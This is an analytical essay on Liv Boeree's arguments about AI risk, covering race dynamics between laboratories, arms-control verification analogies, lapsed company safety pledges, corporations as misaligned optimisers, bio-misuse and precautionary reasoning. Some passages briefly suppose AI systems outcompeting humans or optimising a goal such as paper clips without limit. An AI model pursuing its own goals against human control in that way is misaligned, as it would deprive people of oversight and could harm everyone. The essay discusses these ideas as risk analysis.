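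Nuclear weapons are a better comparison. Boeree told Hear This Idea that the world had cut its warheads from 60,000 to around 12,000. On Clearer Thinking she said there had been 60,000 "live" weapons 30 years earlier and that about 13,000 remained. The Federation of American Scientists puts the peak at roughly 70,000, in 1986, and the total in early 2023 at about 12,500. She slightly understates the fall and dates the peak about seven years too late. "Live" is also too strong for the later figure, since only about 9,600 of those warheads were in military stockpiles and the rest were awaiting dismantlement.

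The big cuts came as the Cold War was ending, when both superpowers had far more warheads than they needed to deter each other, so each could give up thousands without losing much security. They could also check each other's cuts, because satellites can count missile silos and treaties from 1987 onwards let inspectors visit bases. But New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

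Argentina, which she mentions only in passing, may be her most useful example. She praises it for withdrawing from nuclear competition at some risk to itself, but Argentina and its rival Brazil pulled back together, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. This is very close to a two-player assurance game, with inspections assuring each country that the other was also holding back.

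Antarctica was easier to reach agreement on than AI. Twelve countries signed the treaty in 1959, agreeing to keep the continent peaceful, set aside their territorial claims and let each other inspect their bases. Hardly anyone was making money there. A later agreement banned mining in 1991, also before there was an industry to shut down. AI companies already have customers, investors and enormous data centres to pay for.

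Inspectors might be able to count advanced chips as they count missiles, because chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Another episode of Clearer Thinking discusses whether chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could slow AI development. Counting chips would show how fast a company could develop AI, but not how carefully it had tested a model, and companies guard their models as trade secrets. Boeree is excited by zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let one party prove a statement to another without revealing anything else. Greenberg told her about a proposal to use related techniques to confirm that an object is a real warhead without exposing its design. A similar check on AI safety testing would be very valuable, but someone would first have to define "adequately tested" as precisely as physicists can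 define a warhead.

### What leaders can afford

When Boeree posted her talk on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and asked for feedback, a researcher who works on alignment and cooperative AI approved of nearly all of it, but not her appeal to company leaders. Even willing leaders might achieve nothing, the researcher wrote, because "they would just get fired if they tried". The researcher thought it mattered more how much room leaders have to be careful and what they lose by it, and suggested creating conditions in which companies are able to compete on safety, instead of telling them that they should.

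This is a good objection, and Boeree's own words support it. She told Topol that even if the leaders were "perfectly enlightened", the game would still trap them. On Clearer Thinking she described two ways out: changing the rules, or getting all the players to see where their actions lead. She said both seemed equally impossible for something as big as the media industry. The talk's emphasis on leaders is hard to reconcile with these statements. If a board replaces a careful chief executive with one who rushes, the laboratory still rushes.

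Events at OpenAI in November 2023, weeks after the talk, partly illustrated her argument. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Boeree told Topol that she didn't know why they had dismissed him, so the episode doesn't clearly show whether a company will tolerate caution. It does show that formal control of an AI company can give a board little power when employees and investors want something else.

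In the table, a penalty of more than 1 on rushing would solve the problem, because each laboratory would then do better by being careful, whatever its rival did. A regulator, an insurer or departing customers could impose it. Rewarding the careful laboratory only when its rival rushes would not be enough. If its payoff rose from 1 to 2.5, it would do better to stay careful than to rush too, but the rival would still rush, because it would get 4 instead of 3.

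In the talk, Boeree gave some companies credit for moving in the right direction, though Topol recalled her adding that these were still only words. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Kahn (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI Promised 20% of Its Computing Power...* that the company never delivered it. By then, both leaders of the team meant to use it had left, and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

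Anthropic's scaling policy lasted longer. In September 2023 the company committed to stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pausing if the safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a year, which looks a little like the race to the top that Boeree wanted. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to a new model under the policy. But in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. It argued that pausing alone would do little good while others continued, which is almost exactly the reasoning of the chief executive in Boeree's talk.

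The newest promises, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for all AI), are also voluntary. Companies signed the accord with the president on 29 September 2026. According to a White House statement reported by Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors could give each company better evidence that its rivals are being careful. That might be enough in an assurance game, but it would not stop a company that expects to gain by rushing alone.

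## Her public work on AI risk, from 2015 to 2026

Boeree thinks that AI could make life far better for everyone but that the world is on a "lose-lose path". She explained this view in November 2025 in *The Scouts*, an episode of The Last Invention, a documentary podcast about AI. She would love to live in a world of maximum freedom, alongside whatever "fun new species" emerge, but she is "extremely concerned" about the present course. She thinks a narrow path to the better future exists.

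Her account of how everyone loses starts with growth hitting one or more environmental limits, not with a rogue machine. Institutions, ecosystems and people's mental health then break down together. Conflicts follow, in a world that still has nuclear weapons. The result might be a permanently diminished civilisation or human extinction.

The podcast calls her a "scout", its name for someone who thinks people can and perhaps should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), provided they prepare for it together. She also interviews people who want to stop building it. According to the show notes of her own podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, she spoke with the heads of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the MIT physicist Tegmark, in a May 2025 episode she titled "Why Superintelligent AI Should Not Be Built".

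### From the poker press to her own podcast

Boeree began raising concerns about AI in 2015, when few people outside the field took the subject seriously. That January, Max Tegmark had brought AI researchers and their critics together in Puerto Rico. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who attended, told The Last Invention that universities had completely ignored the problem. At the end of the meeting, Elon Musk promised $10 million for safety research.

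Many of the same people later signed a set of principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, which the podcast conflates with the earlier meeting. One principle was that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". Tegmark thinks competition has since compromised nearly all of the principles, which is consistent with Boeree's argument in her 2023 TED talk.

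Her early audience was mostly poker players. Zhang's profile of her appeared in HuffPost in November 2016, and in March 2017 the site PokerStrategy published an item headed "Liv Boeree on the dangers of Artificial Intelligence". In August 2022 she discussed AI and existential risk for a general audience on the Lex Fridman Podcast, along with poker, aliens and the idea that the world is a simulation.

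Her films about Moloch began with beauty filters, and by 2023 she was applying the same idea to AI. That year she released a 90-minute interview about AI and corporate incentives with Daniel Schmachtenberger, who studies threats to civilisation. She also held a public conversation with Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against the harms of social media.

She launched the Win-Win podcast shortly before she appeared on Hear This Idea in late July 2023. The interview's date is clear because she and her interviewer discussed a room-temperature superconductor that a group of little-known scientists had announced two days earlier. She bet that the announcement was an honest mistake, and she was right. She didn't give a probability, so her correct bet is only weak evidence of how well calibrated she is.

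AI has since become the podcast's main subject. Of the 15 episodes from May 2025 to 1 April 2026, nine mention AI, superintelligence or particular AI models in their titles, including the last six. One of these, from February 2026, was the first paid partnership on her channel. She interviewed an engineer from Google DeepMind about a project in which language models played 900,000 hands of poker against each other. Boeree wrote in the notes that the views were her own but that there were "direct financial incentives" behind the interview. The disclosure is clear, but it is still awkward for someone who criticises the AI race to take money from one of the companies in it, and a second such deal would be harder to dismiss.

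### Companies as misaligned machines

Boeree thinks AI would be dangerous even without a race between laboratories. On Hear This Idea she defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and concluded that people will use AI wherever it makes money. Drinks companies will use it to sell more alcohol, and meth dealers to sell more meth. In her view, a corporation's main goal is profit for its shareholders, and markets ignore anything without a price. AI makes such a company better at pursuing a goal that was already wrong, and she told Topol that "the last thing you want is more speed" when you are pointing in the wrong direction.

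Suppose a product gives its buyers and owners $10 of benefit and does $12 of harm to everyone else. A million sales leave the world $2 million worse off. If AI-written advertising doubles the sales, the loss doubles to $4 million, even though the company makes more money. But if the harm were only $8, the same advertising would double a $2 million gain. AI might also reduce the harm from each sale, and Boeree hopes it will help to produce clean energy. Whether her argument holds therefore depends on the industry. To extend it to the whole economy, she would have to show that harmful industries do more harm than useful ones do good. She points to 50 years of damage to the natural world, but she doesn't attempt that comparison, and she credits capitalism with her warm home and good food.

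Her interviewer asked why, if companies resemble badly aligned AI, none of them has ruined the world. In an answer included in the episode's notes, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, calls corporations "extremely stupid". Gwern argues that a million employees are nowhere near a million times as clever as one, and that a well-run company can't copy itself reliably, so it never spreads through the economy as a fitter virus spreads through a population. The notes also quote research by Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West on more than 23,000 listed companies, which found that profit per employee shrinks as companies grow.

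Boeree replied that many of these inefficiencies come from human limits. People are slow, and they care about status. She would expect a system of AI agents to become more productive per agent as it grows. The difference could be very large. Suppose output rises with the number of workers raised to some power. If the power is 0.9, then 1,024 times as many workers produce 512 times as much. If it is 1.1, they produce 2,048 times as much. (Both powers are invented for illustration.)

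She gave no evidence for the more dramatic case, and admitted that she had never run a team of more than three people. AI agents also have to divide up work and check the results, and copies of one system share its blind spots. But her argument doesn't require increasing returns, because companies run by AI could be much more formidable than today's if they lost only some of the human friction. Gwern's point about copying also supports her argument, since software, unlike a company, can be copied perfectly. One of her recommendations that day was "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

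The economist Tyler Cowen made a different objection on Win-Win in January 2026. He thinks slow institutions and slow adoption will limit AI more than any lack of ability, and that people who worry about AI risk pay too little attention to market signals. Boeree's Apple listing for the episode calls AI hype "(Probably) Overblown", but the title elsewhere omits "Probably". Her own view of markets suggests a partial reply. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end, so investors have little reason to factor that possibility into share prices. The reply is only partial because people who expected to die soon would save less, which should raise interest rates.

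Boeree proposes regulation as the remedy. Governments make casinos do some checks for addiction and penalise companies that pollute. She says this has worked imperfectly but has slowed the damage, and is the best mechanism anyone has found so far. Her interviewer added that liability matters too. A customer poisoned by a McDonald's meal knows whom to sue, but it is unclear who is responsible when one company leases an AI model to another and something goes wrong.

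### Viruses and censors

In January 2024 Boeree warned Topol that chatbots could make it easier to create a dangerous virus. Someone who wants to build a bomb can already study chemistry, but getting a degree is a high barrier. She had come across a paper on whether language models could widen access to DNA synthesis, and she feared a chatbot might tell a terrorist which suppliers check orders least strictly.

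She said the obvious solution, a central authority that decides who can read what, would also be an "awful outcome". She described the choice as between tyranny and "self-terminating chaos", and said she didn't know how to avoid both.

As her example about lax suppliers suggests, governments could address part of the problem by requiring every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders, which wouldn't restrict what anybody reads. AI companies can also limit what their chatbots explain. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025 mainly to prevent this kind of misuse. Neither measure is complete, since someone could buy a synthesis machine or download a model and remove its safeguards.

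Boeree was still asking the question in March 2026, when she interviewed Greg Lukianoff, who leads the free-speech group FIRE, at a FIRE event. She wrote in her notes that AI gives governments tools for mass censorship and surveillance, and that it also puts hazardous information within reach of violent people, which increases the pressure on governments to clamp down.

### Precaution and the bankroll

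For the worst risks, Boeree relies on the precautionary principle, the idea that people who want to do something possibly catastrophic should first show that it is safe. Governments can introduce casino rules and pollution fines after harm has occurred because there is still time to correct mistakes, but that doesn't work for a disaster that people can't recover from.

She invoked it when Topol raised the views of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain. Both expected humans to stay in charge. Boeree said she deeply hoped they were right but hadn't heard a compelling argument from either. She said that when somebody else's gamble puts so many people's lives at stake, even a very small risk calls for something like airtight proof that a system will do exactly what its makers want.

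Nobody can prove that about a large language model or most medicines. Taken literally, her standard would conflict with a scout's aims because it would forbid advanced AI altogether.

A calculation of expected value is less strict. Say that success brings a benefit B, catastrophe costs L, and the probability of catastrophe is p. Going ahead has a positive expected value if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means that

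p < B/(B + L)

If catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as success is good, the probability of catastrophe has to be below about 0.1%. This is a strict test, but a developer could pass it without proving anything.

The choice is also usually between building something now and building it later. If a year of safety work would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, and the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, the work would prevent 10 units of expected harm. Waiting makes sense unless the delay would do more harm than that. LeCun and Ng could accept this arithmetic and still think the 5% estimate is absurd.

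Another reason for poker players to be cautious is that they can go broke. Boeree told Topol that people were "gambling so high" with AI, but she didn't compare the world to a player's bankroll, the money set aside for playing, though the comparison supports her case. A player with a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet gets the highest expected value by staking the whole bankroll every time. Each bet multiplies the money by 1.2 on average, and ten bets multiply it by about 6.2. But the chance of winning all ten is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. The average is high only because those few players end up with 1,024 times their starting money, while everyone else ends up with nothing.

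Gamblers who want their money to grow over the long run use the Kelly criterion, a formula that here gives a stake of 20% of the bankroll on each bet. With six wins and four losses, the player finishes 22% ahead. After ten straight losses, the player would still have about 11% of the starting money.

Boeree's advice that donors give all their donations to one charity doesn't conflict with this, because a failed donation, unlike human extinction, leaves other donors able to carry on. Small risks also add up if companies keep taking them. If each new model had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 50 releases without one would be about 60%.

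But no one can use the bankroll rule to work out how dangerous AI is. The poker player knows that the odds are 60%, while LeCun, Ng and Boeree disagree about the odds for AI. Refusing every bet is also risky, because the compulsory bets in a poker tournament keep rising and a player who folds every hand gets knocked out. Boeree also worries about climate change and nuclear war, and she said on Hear This Idea that AI might help address them. The rule is a better argument for lowering the stakes, such as by releasing a model to a few users first and keeping the ability to withdraw it, than for demanding proof.

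Boeree is much less cautious about some other technologies. In August 2025 she presented nuclear power as "The Rad Future We Need", and in her notes for a November episode with the British politician Katie Lam she complained of an "inappropriate fear of risk" in Britain. Supporters of nuclear power often blame that fear for making reactors slow and expensive to build. Her positions are consistent if she applies the precautionary principle only to damage the world could never recover from, and not to disasters like Chernobyl, which was terrible but which people were able to learn from.

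### Keeping the game going

Boeree calls the opposite of Moloch "Win-Win". On Hear This Idea she described Moloch as whatever permanently cuts off "emergent complexity", and Win-Win as whatever allows more of it. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paper clips fills the universe with them. Boeree objects partly because such a universe would be incredibly boring. She borrows from the book *Finite and Infinite Games* the idea that some players only want to win the game in front of them, while others want everyone to be able to keep playing. She also prefers "protopia", meaning a society that keeps evolving, to "utopia", which sounds finished.

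Her interviewer pointed out that white noise is extremely complex, since it has no short description. Boeree answered that she means a mixture of pattern and randomness. They agreed on the image of milk stirred into coffee, which is most interesting while still swirling.

A harder problem is that complexity isn't the same as a good life. Wars are complex, and so is factory farming, which Boeree opposes. Ending factory farming might even make the planet slightly simpler. Her other test, for which she quotes the philosopher Forrest Landry's line "Love is that which enables choice", works better here because a pig in a crate has almost no choices.

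Variety and choice can still conflict. Boeree would like the universe to contain everything possible, including a city as grim as the one in *Blade Runner*, but she noticed that a real dystopia wouldn't let people leave. Her interviewer compared this to voluntary slavery. She accepted the comparison, and he remarked that they were "getting into some ethical problems".

Her practical ideas for reaching such a future are mostly about helping people disagree better. She admires the Society Library, a nonprofit that maps the arguments on contentious questions, and interviewed its founder, Jamie Joyce, in June 2025. The nonprofit's map of the debate over the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California took eight full-time analysts about eight months, and she hopes AI could speed up that kind of work.

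In April 2026 she tried something similar on AI policy, hosting an "anti-debate", a format from the producer Stephanie Lepp, on whether governments or markets should control AI. The guests were Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom she had already interviewed on The Win-Win Podcast. They argued in the usual way for about half an hour. Then each tried to state the other's case as strongly as possible, looked for weaknesses, and worked towards a position both could accept. This last stage took up 26 of the episode's 86 minutes.

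### Who is listening

Public figures for Boeree's audience are incomplete. In March 2026 her podcast's Castbox page showed 154 subscribers and 3,890 plays for 56 episodes, or about 69 plays an episode. The podcast is also on YouTube, Apple and Spotify, so its total audience could be many times larger.

There is better evidence that she can get influential people to talk to her. Her guests in 2025 included Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, and Dominic Cummings, a former chief adviser to the British prime minister. Other journalists also use her as a guide to the subject. Before *The Scouts*, she appeared in The Last Invention's *Playing the Wrong Game* (2025), an episode about how researchers used games to develop AI.

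Guest lists and play counts can't show whether Boeree has changed anyone's mind or any law. The anti-debate would be a good place to start measuring changes of mind. Some debate organisers poll their audience before and after the event, and Boeree could ask her viewers for a probability both times.
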